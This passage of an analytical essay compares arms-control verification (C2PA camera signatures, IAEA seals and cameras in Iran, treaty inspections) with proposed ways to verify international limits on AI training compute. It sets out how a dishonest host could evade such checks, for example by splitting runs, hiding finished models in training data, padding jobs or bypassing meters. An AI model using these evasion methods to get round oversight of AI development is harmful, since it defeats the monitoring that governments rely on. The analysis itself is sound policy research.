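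Another Nikon camera disproved the premise that a signed picture must have come through the camera's lens. On 27 August 2025 the company released software that let its Z6III sign pictures under the C2PA standard. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken, without breaking any cryptography, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). He put a picture from a camera without the signing function on the Z6III's memory card. Then he used the multiple exposure mode, which blends two pictures, to combine it with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The Z6III signed the result, and a public verification tool accepted it.

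Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could still sign pictures. Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued, but the picture still passed verification because the available tools did not check for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack made them check, his pictures failed.

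Revocation also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance. When a signing key is stolen, a trusted timestamp can show that a picture was signed before the theft, so its credentials can still be trusted. Timestamps could not help here, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

In arms control, the inspector and the host each try to rule out such flaws. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the inspector's process, called authentication, builds confidence that a device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. The host's process, called certification, checks that the device is safe and leaks no information. The two can conflict, since a host that keeps a device for a week to examine it also has a week to tamper with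 it.

Anderson describes one way to manage this. One side builds several identical devices, and the other chooses which to dismantle and which to install. If the builder has rigged one device out of ten and the other side dismantles nine, the rigged one gets installed only one time in ten. Rigging all ten would expose the builder if the examiners could recognise the trick, but they might not. The Nikon flaw came from how an ordinary feature interacted with the signing function, and taking the camera apart would probably not have revealed it.

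A perfect camera can still record a false scene. If someone pointed it at a good screen showing an AI-generated explosion, the signature would be valid. Somebody made the Borhan Street clip in much the same way, by filming a screen. A camera that measured distance might detect that the scene was flat, but it would not detect that people were acting or that soldiers had moved a wrecked drone from another field. Seismometers have the same weakness. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear explosion in a cavity under Mississippi, and the cavity made the seismic waves about 70 times weaker. A nearby seismometer could have accurately recorded and signed those waves, and the explosion would still have looked smaller than it was.

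Signed footage is still useful because it rules out the easiest forgeries, and staging a scene takes people and equipment that may leave traces. But it would be a mistake to ignore unsigned footage. Most witnesses to a strike or an accident will film it on whatever phone they have, and for years many of those phones will not sign anything. A rule that dismissed their footage would help a government hide what happened.

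### Signatures that have to last

People most often take the premise about cryptography for granted. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and then a candidate for an American standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reported that in tests on HAWK-256, a weaker version, the model took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could sign messages. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the scheme with a different mathematical method.

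The attack did not affect any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was fortunate because the world is just now choosing new algorithms and can still drop the weak ones. A treaty archive cannot benefit in the same way if a weakness in signatures made in 2026 is discovered in 2040.

A large enough quantum computer could work out secret keys from public ones in older schemes such as RSA and ECDSA. ECDSA is the scheme in Sandia's account of the test-ban stations. *The Signature Supply Chain* notes that no quantum computer can do this yet. CyberScoop reports that the US government is due to formally deprecate RSA and similar methods by 2030.

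Once a signature scheme is broken, a forger can produce a reading dated 2026 with a valid signature. Governments can also disown real readings by saying that anyone might have forged them. This excuse is easy to test if the attack has been published, like the one on HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. But a government that had found an attack in secret would not demonstrate it, so others could not run the same test.

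An archive can protect old signatures by adding new ones. While ECDSA is still sound, the archive checks the original signature and bundles the reading with that signature, the certificate and the revocation list. It then gets an outside authority to timestamp the bundle using a newer algorithm. If ECDSA later fails, the timestamp shows that the signature already existed when only the holder of the key could have made it. The archive has to repeat this before the newer algorithm fails, and it should not wait for news of an attack, because an attacker may keep it secret. It would also be sensible for several governments to keep their own copies of the bundle's hash, because a hash that rivals have all held since 2026 remains good evidence of the date even if every signature scheme fails.

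New sensors should use post-quantum signatures from the start. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which rest on different mathematics. NIST also recommends planning for replacement, and its *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the goal as changing algorithms without interrupting operations. This is difficult for a sealed sensor under concrete. If the verifier can update the sensor's software remotely, the host will fear that updates could add spying functions. If nobody can, replacing a broken algorithm means digging up the sensor.

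Simmons's chain reduces the risk, because the parties do not have to use the same algorithm. If one unit used ML-DSA and another used SLH-DSA, an attack on one scheme would leave the other signature intact. But both schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message, so moving to them from the strict forms of RSA would reopen the subliminal channel. The host would again need to help choose the random numbers.

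## On-site inspection and continuous monitoring

Inspectors on site can follow up on what they see, for example by asking someone to open a locked door, while a sealed sensor measures only what its designers chose in advance. Inspectors can also choose when and where to look, bring their own instruments and question the people who work there. This makes it much harder for the host to stage a false scene.

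A host can stage a display that resembles an inspection without giving up any control. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition hall near Moscow to see the launch canister of the 9M729, a cruise missile. The United States said the missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russian officers gave its range as 480 kilometres. The visitors could not check this figure, since Russia had chosen the day, the hall and the canister. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

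### Rights and practice

The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect in 1988. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use, and an optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives its inspectors wider access. The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

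| Regime | Access | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Short-notice visits to declared sites: 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10. Up to 30 resident inspectors at one factory on each side | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; inspections ran for 13 years |
| New START | 18 visits a year to declared bases and other sites, with 32 hours' notice before arrival in the country | 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020; Russia later refused to resume |
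| IAEA safeguards | Regular visits to declared facilities. Under the Additional Protocol, 24 hours' notice for other places, or two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Frequent visits, with seals and cameras in between |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits to declared plants and stores. Challenge inspections anywhere, with 12 hours' notice before arrival | Members destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents by July 2023; no member has ever requested a challenge inspection |

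The effort varies a great deal by country. In Iran, the IAEA used to carry out hundreds of inspections a year, which took more than 1,000 person-days, according to Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

New START shows why it matters that inspectors choose what to inspect. When they reached a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the host opened it so that they could count the covered warheads. If a host had lied about one missile in ten, each count would have had a 10% chance of exposing a lie, and ten counts would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

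The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. To make sure the factory wasn't also shipping SS-20s, American inspectors lived nearby for years and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry one.

Challenge inspections are the strongest of these rights on paper. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Governments have probably held back from requesting these inspections because naming a site may reveal an intelligence source and a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

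Copying this procedure for AI would be a mistake. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspection team arrives in the country to let it into the disputed area, though inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. The procedure makes sense for a chemical plant because residues are hard to remove completely and equipment has to leave by road. A company could delete a model in minutes or send a copy abroad over a network, which inspectors at the exits would not see.

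### Seals and cameras

Inspectors also need to know what happened between visits. Continuity of knowledge is unbroken assurance that nobody has changed or moved an item since inspectors last measured it. If the seal on a container of uranium is intact, inspectors may only have to check the seal, but if it is broken, they have to measure the uranium again.

The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes around the ends of a wire. Before issuing it, technicians record random marks on the inside. An inspector later cuts the wire and sends the cap to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the record. A host could easily substitute another cap, but to avoid detection it would have to reproduce marks it cannot see without opening the original.

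Other seals use a loop of optical fibres. In one type, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random as the inspector closes the seal, and light shining through the rest makes a pattern that the inspector photographs. An electronic type sends pulses of light around the loop and records the time of any interruption.

IAEA surveillance cameras photograph nuclear material at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove it. If moving a heavy container takes an hour, a picture every ten minutes should catch it several times. The camera sits in a sealed housing with a backup battery and digitally signs each picture. Inspectors know something is wrong if a picture is missing, a signature is invalid or the view has shifted. If the pictures are dark for an hour, the cause could be theft or a failed light bulb, but either way the IAEA can't rely on the camera for that hour and has to check the material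 some other way.

Seals and cameras mostly reveal tampering rather than prevent it, and they can fail to reveal it. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory under Roger Johnston tested more than 200 kinds of seal used by companies and governments and found ways to defeat all of them, usually quickly and with simple tools. Using several measures together helps, because a host that can copy a seal still has to avoid the camera pointing at it.

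### Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor much more than its uranium, including the workshops that made parts for the centrifuges that enrich it. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped honoring its remaining commitments but agreed that the IAEA's cameras could keep recording. The IAEA would not see the footage unless the deal was revived.

This compromise depended on recordings that stayed in Iran. After an attack on one centrifuge workshop, inspectors examined its four cameras in September 2021. Bloomberg (2021), citing a confidential IAEA document, reported that one camera was in pieces and that its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Nobody could establish what that camera had recorded. The IAEA (2022) later concluded that it could not fully recover its knowledge of how many centrifuge parts Iran had made since February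 2021.

In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment installed for the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) lists 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant, which were all stored in Iran under IAEA seals. About 40 other cameras stayed because they belonged to Iran's basic safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA explained that rebuilding the record would require Iran's own production records, extra inspections and a check that the stored recordings were complete. Even if all that went well, it expected serious difficulty in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. In September 2025, IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agency would not be able to restore continuity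 of knowledge about centrifuges, two of their main parts, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate.

The IAEA regularly inspected the uranium itself until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. At the start of the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The estimated total contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency aims to check such material every month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), but it has not been able to check this stock since the attacks began.

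Inspectors may find it easier to account for Iran's uranium than for its centrifuges. Rauf, who once headed verification and security policy at the IAEA, notes that the agency has a count of tagged uranium cylinders from just before the attacks. If Iran presented all of them, inspectors could weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. If some were missing, Iran could say they were under the rubble, and checking this would mean digging through contaminated debris and unexploded bombs. Inspectors have no recent count of the centrifuges, so if they found 1,000 in a warehouse, they would not know whether Iran had another 1,000 elsewhere.

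Inspectors regained some access and then lost most of it again. By February 2026 they had returned to every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction, but to none of the bombed ones. They had to stop work after the new war began on 28 February. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records one inspection in the following months, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June. In September the EU complained in a statement that there had been no inspections in the latest reporting period. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 12–15 September.

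Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has seen regular traffic at the tunnel entrance on commercial satellite images, but without access it cannot tell what the vehicles are doing.

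Iran's atomic energy chief said in August that inspectors could not visit bombed sites without an agreed procedure for wartime conditions (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV). By November, Iran was refusing to discuss resuming inspections while President Trump threatened further attacks. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that the ambassador accused the agency of blaming the victim. The IAEA maintains that the safeguards agreement remains binding and that Iran cannot make cooperation depend on the removal of threats.

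Iran also wants information about its programme kept from its enemies. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Tehran stressed the confidentiality of the IAEA's work and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme. Both a government hiding material and one that only expected more bombing would say this.

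### When reassurance is also intelligence

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough to be confident that its rival is doing the same.
2. The access that provides this confidence also shows the rival's weaknesses, such as where its forces are and how to destroy them.
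3. If the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely give, there will be no agreement, even if both would rather have the limits than an arms race.

In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and American officials later told The New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed targets in Iraq, including buildings of its security services. Iraq therefore had some reason to restrict the inspectors, whether or not it was hiding weapons.

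This argument explains why some agreements are easier than others. Satellites can count missile silos, so New START's inspectors had relatively little left to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites a harder case from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector trying to find out which will probably see trade secrets. Daley places large AI data centres between the two. They take up a lot of space and power, but the same chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day.

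Daley thinks AI makes the trade-off worse over time. Even daily counts of working chips might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. A rival can store those counts and analyse them again with better models in five years. The host therefore releases less, the verifier becomes less certain, and politicians who oppose the agreement demand more access. This is plausible, but no one has yet been able to observe it under an AI agreement. Past negotiators often found a level of access that both sides could accept, though in 1963 Washington and Moscow could not even agree on the number of inspections for a test ban.

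Coe and Vaynman also assume, in the third step of their argument, that more assurance means more exposure. Much of the technical work on inspection is meant to weaken that link.

### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. During a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also offer inspectors a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

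Another listed measure is logging off computers. In a chemical plant, this hides the customer database but leaves the pipes and tanks in view. In a data centre, it would hide almost everything an inspector had come to check, except the hardware.

### Information barriers

Sometimes a measurement that provides evidence would also reveal secrets. Radiation readings from a nuclear warhead can show that it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but the full set could expose secret details of its design. A device called an information barrier takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the result. In the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices of this kind, using a green light for a pass and a red light for a fail.

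Like a sealed sensor, such a device must satisfy both a host worried about leaks and a verifier worried about false results. Inspectors can test it on a container with no plutonium, which should produce a red light, but this test will not reveal a hidden switch that the host turns on only when a fake warhead is inside. The verifier will suspect such a switch in any device the host built, and the host will not allow a device the verifier built near a warhead.

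Britain and Norway spent several years designing an information barrier together, partly to see whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part without learning how to make them. As with sealed sensors, choosing at random which copies to dismantle helps guard against tampering. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II computer. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage warhead inspections decades later, and it is simple enough for experts to examine in detail.

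A similar approach would not work for a device that has to follow the traffic between thousands of AI chips, because the device would need modern electronics with billions of transistors, which neither side could check completely. The green light would also reveal information if the verifier could ask many different questions, since a hundred yes-or-no answers about a training run might together describe it fairly well. Daley proposes letting the host audit what each instrument collects, keeps and discloses, and testing in advance what an adversary could learn from repeated questions. That would address leaks through the instruments, but a rival could still combine the answers with what its spies already know.

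### Watching a room from outside it

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to monitor a room without cameras or frequent visits. The researchers set up radio antennas in a container holding barrels that stood in for stored weapons. Radio waves bounce off the walls and everything inside, so the received signal works like a fingerprint of the room and changes if somebody moves a barrel.

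A host could defeat a simple version by recording the fingerprint, emptying the room and playing the recording back. To prevent this, the researchers added 20 mirrors that reflect radio waves and can turn to different angles. Each combination of angles gives a different fingerprint.

On a single initial visit, inspectors confirm what is in the room, measure the fingerprints for many randomly chosen combinations and keep the results secret. Later, from abroad, they name one of those combinations. The host turns the mirrors to match and sends back a new measurement, which the inspectors compare with their own. Even if each mirror had only ten positions, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, far too many for the host to have recorded in advance.

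In the experiment, the system could tell an undisturbed room from one in which somebody had moved the contents. It also revealed much less than a camera would, because a fingerprint does not give a recognisable picture. A host might still train a machine-learning model on thousands of its own measurements to predict the right answer for a new combination. How long the inspectors can stay away therefore depends on how quickly the host can collect measurements and how well such models learn from them.

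The researchers suggest data centres as one use for the method. Some of them had earlier tested a related system inside a server, and it detected the insertion of thin metal needles. But a weapons store can stay untouched for months, while technicians in a large data centre replace failed parts every day. Each repair would change the fingerprint, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe the explanation for the change or return to check it. The method would suit a sealed room of spare chips better than a working hall, but it would not detect a change of software in either place.

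### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose a host declares a hall with 1,000 racks, each holding 72 AI chips. Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and label the racks with tags that break when removed. They need to open only a random sample of the racks. If they choose the sample after the host has made its declaration, and can recognise undeclared chips when they see them, the chance of finding at least one altered rack is as follows.

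| Racks with undeclared chips | Inspectors open 100 racks | Inspectors open 300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at finding large violations, but only in halls that the host has declared.

A power meter would catch some errors in the declaration, but it is less sensitive. If each rack uses about 130 kilowatts, the hall's 1,000 racks need 130 megawatts, and ten extra racks would add only 1%. A change in the weather could alter the power used for cooling by more than that.

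Cabling is more useful for inspectors to control, because training a large model usually requires fast connections between thousands of chips. If an agreement allowed a data hall to serve customers but not to train large models, the host could remove some of the cables between racks, and inspectors could seal the empty sockets. To start training, the host would have to break the seals and reinstall the cables, probably over several days and in view of any cameras. The host would lose some flexibility, since many permitted jobs also use fast connections. Inspectors could also install sealed instruments on the remaining cables, but how much they could learn from these about the chips' work is a separate problem.

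Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The comparison rates how feasible each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. Krawec works through three in detail:

- The IAEA's database of open sources collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts correct its automatic labels. Krawec rates a public version for AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.
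- Under the voluntary reporting scheme, states tell the IAEA more than they have to, such as extra details of trade. AI companies could do the same with audits and misuse. Krawec gives this a medium rating because it depends on the companies' willingness.
- A physical inventory listing itemises all the nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates it low, since it needs an international body with the power to demand it.

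The ratings measure how easy the tools would be to introduce. Ranking the tools by how much they would prove about a dishonest host would almost reverse the order. Anyone can post a forged document for the database to collect, and a company can leave an awkward fact out of a voluntary report. The inventory is the most valuable of the three, but only if inspectors can visit and count what it lists. Otherwise it is another declaration from an interested party. Krawec does recommend comparing open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks with one another, as the IAEA does, which would make a lie harder to maintain. The database would be a reasonable place to start, as long as nobody treated it as verification.

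### Uranium, centrifuges and software

Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts because uranium does not multiply. For any period at a given site,

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Measurement errors mean that a balance of physical material is seldom exactly zero, but if 30 kilograms are missing from a store, they have gone somewhere else. This kind of accounting doesn't work for model weights, because a host can copy a model to another country while the original stays in place, with its hash unchanged and the seal on the server unbroken.

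Uranium also takes time to convert to weapons use. The reactor fuel at Bushehr is enriched to at most about 4.5%, and turning it into material for a bomb would require chemical processing and an enrichment plant. Even uranium enriched to 60% needs further work, so the IAEA's target of checking it once a month gives some chance of a timely warning. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within minutes, so seeing it comply one day tells an inspector very little about whether it will comply the next.

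Chips are better suited to inspection than the software that runs on them, because a host cannot copy them and cannot make more without advanced factories. In this way they resemble centrifuges more than uranium, so Iran's example is discouraging. The IAEA failed to recover its count of centrifuges because it could no longer monitor production. A verifier of AI chips would face a similar gap, since companies sold millions of chips before anyone agreed to count them. A treaty could place inspectors or cameras at the few factories that make the most advanced chips, much as the INF Treaty did at Votkinsk, and track each new chip from there. For chips already in use, the verifier would have to rely on sales records and hosts' declarations.

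## Verifying how AI computing power was used

A verifier that knew the location of every AI chip would still not know how the chips had been used. Suppose two governments agree that anyone on their territory who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must declare it. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the limit is a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The rule allows training above the limit but gives each side notice of the other's largest training runs, so that it can ask about the resulting models.

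Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training itself. A verifier would need much the same evidence for either rule, because both depend on how large the host's training runs were.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. For this rule, the verifier has to establish that:

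1. The work the host declared took place as described.
2. The declared models have the required properties, which here means that every run declared as small really was small.
3. The chips in known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, or scattered groups of chips, large enough to break the rule.

A host that wants to cheat only has to defeat one of these checks, and it will choose the weakest.

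Baker and colleagues also describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle serve all four subgoals. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

### Re-running a sample

A host that has secretly trained a large model has to explain what its chips were doing at the time, so it may declare work that never took place. To declare a training run, the host supplies the code, the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier can test the declaration by re-execution, which means running the declared code on the declared data from one checkpoint and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

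Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so the verifier samples segments at random, as inspectors do with missiles or racks. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them,

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 re-runs have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to about 45%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 re-runs. The number of re-runs needed does not grow with the length of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had falsified 0.1% of its records, however many records there were.

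These figures depend on three assumptions:

- The host fixed the log before the verifier chose the sample, for instance by lodging its hash. Otherwise it could wait for the choice and do only the chosen segments honestly.
- The verifier chose at random, and the host could not predict or influence the choice.
- Every false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it, and every true one passes.

A 45% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a host that has to cheat repeatedly. If it falsified 1% of its log every month and faced 60 re-runs each time, its chance of going undetected for six months would be under 3%. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a government trying to cheat in secret loses if it is detected even once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught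 exceeds the expected gain.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, partly because an honest segment may not match exactly when it is re-run. Chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. Over billions of sums, such differences may move an honest re-run slightly away from the declared checkpoint, so the verifier must decide how large a difference to accept. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Still, if one honest segment in 1,000 failed by accident, an audit of 300 segments would raise a false alarm about a quarter of the time.

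False segments can also pass. A host could hide a finished model inside the "training data" and write code that copies it out. The re-run would then reach the declared checkpoint even though the host had done no training. To prevent this, the verifier can require the model to start from random numbers and see its data in a random order, which makes the result much harder to arrange in advance. The verifier can also check whether the model best remembers the data it supposedly saw last. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes.

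Sampling is a poor defence against a host that joins parts of two real runs and declares them as one. Every segment passes except the one containing the join. If there are 1,000 segments, re-running 60 at random has only a 6% chance of including it. Checking every segment with a test that needs little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights, would work better.

The re-runs also need a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster of machines that the verifier supplies and guards, in a building where the host controls what information leaves. Like an information barrier, the cluster might release only a pass or a fail. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases one of its schemes on a larger version, a data centre that both sides have checked. Rival governments have not yet built either kind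 of facility.

### Large runs declared as small ones

A host can conceal a violation even when all its declarations are accurate. For example, it could train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations but declare eight runs of 5 × 10^24 each, with each run continuing from the model the previous one produced, and re-execution would confirm all eight.

The size of a single run is fairly easy to work out. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations is roughly

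6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. To expose a split run, the verifier has to find out where each run started. If the model began as random numbers, the run stands alone. If it began as an earlier model, the agreement should count the operations that went into that model too, and should require the host to declare where it came from.

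Many agreements would also attach conditions to large models, such as a test for dangerous abilities. The verifier would have to test a model without being able to copy it, and the host would have to run the test without learning how to cheat on it. Confidential computing, a feature that several makers now build into AI chips, lets two parties put their secrets into a program they have both approved and take out only the agreed result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated checks of this kind, and Lawfare presents their work as evidence that AI verification without sharing secrets is already possible. But all three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, and a government determined to defeat the test would be much harder to deal with.

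### Accounting for the chips' time

A host that declares three training runs accurately may have left out a fourth. To find it, the verifier can estimate how much work the chips could have done and compare this with how much the host declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes that cloud companies report each customer's use twice a year, gives the basic formula:

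operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and all of them were busy for 30 days. If the verifier assumes a utilisation of 40%, they did

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

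The host has declared only 8 × 10^24, so nearly a quarter of the expected work seems to be missing. But the declaration is correct if the real utilisation was 31%. That figure would not be suspicious by itself, because Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

A gap of this size also has a common innocent explanation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. If it repeats one full pass through the model at every step, the chips do about a third more operations than the standard formula counts. A host that did this at 40% utilisation would honestly declare about 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

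A dishonest host could exploit the same uncertainty by running its chips at 40%, declaring 31% and using the difference, about 2.4 × 10^24 operations a month, for secret training. One month of this would not break the rule, but five months would, and so would one month in five such data centres. The verifier therefore has to add up unexplained work across months and sites.

One remedy is to assume that the host runs its chips about as efficiently as good engineers can, and to make it account for any shortfall. This would penalise honest hosts with less skilled engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such hosts technical help, perhaps for a fee, though a government may not want to teach its rival how to train models faster.

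#### Power and other signals

Power sensors can narrow the range, since chips usually draw more power when they work harder. But power use also depends on the kind of operation, how much data the chips move and how well the building cools them. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Power data alone cannot identify what computing work was done, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that combined power data with network traffic and chip activity to detect training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software is less accurate when training is spread over several providers. A host could also conceal work by adding useless instructions to a permitted job, so that the job seems to need the extra power and time, or by running a cable around the meter.

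#### Reports from the chips

A chip could report which code and data it used. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version, and that software can then sign the report. This form of attestation could provide more detail than any sensor outside the chip. Developers have released a limited open-source version that links a model to the code and data that produced it.

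The rule needs something stronger, because a host would withhold the statement for any undeclared run. The chip would have to record all its work in a way the host could not switch off or edit, and recognise a model even when a program had disguised it. Nobody has solved this problem. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If a government decided it could not trust the chips already in use, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

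#### Taps on the cables

Network taps copy the data passing along a cable, so they can work with chips that neither side trusts. Taps on the links between individual chips would be the most revealing, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. But companies often build these links into the chips or the hardware around them, so they would have to redesign that hardware to add taps.

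It is easier to tap the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a device for this purpose:

1. The device hashes all the data entering or leaving, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. A passive glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the host can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.
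3. The host keeps the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host takes the matching data to a guarded facility and shows that the declared work produces the same output.

A host might hide messages in the labels attached to each data packet or in the packets' timing, so the device rewrites the labels and evens out the timing.

This design is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving over the network, but it would not stop a host from training a secret model. Such a model is less useful if it can't leave the building, though the host could still use it there, and a technician might carry it out on a disk unless guards were watching. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps of this kind would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and expects that taps inside the building would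 need to be introduced gradually.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours a milder measure than removing cables and sealing the sockets. For example, a host could arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry customers' questions and the model's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The verifier would not need to see any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

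### Data centres nobody has declared

The verifier cannot put taps or sensors in a building it does not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls.
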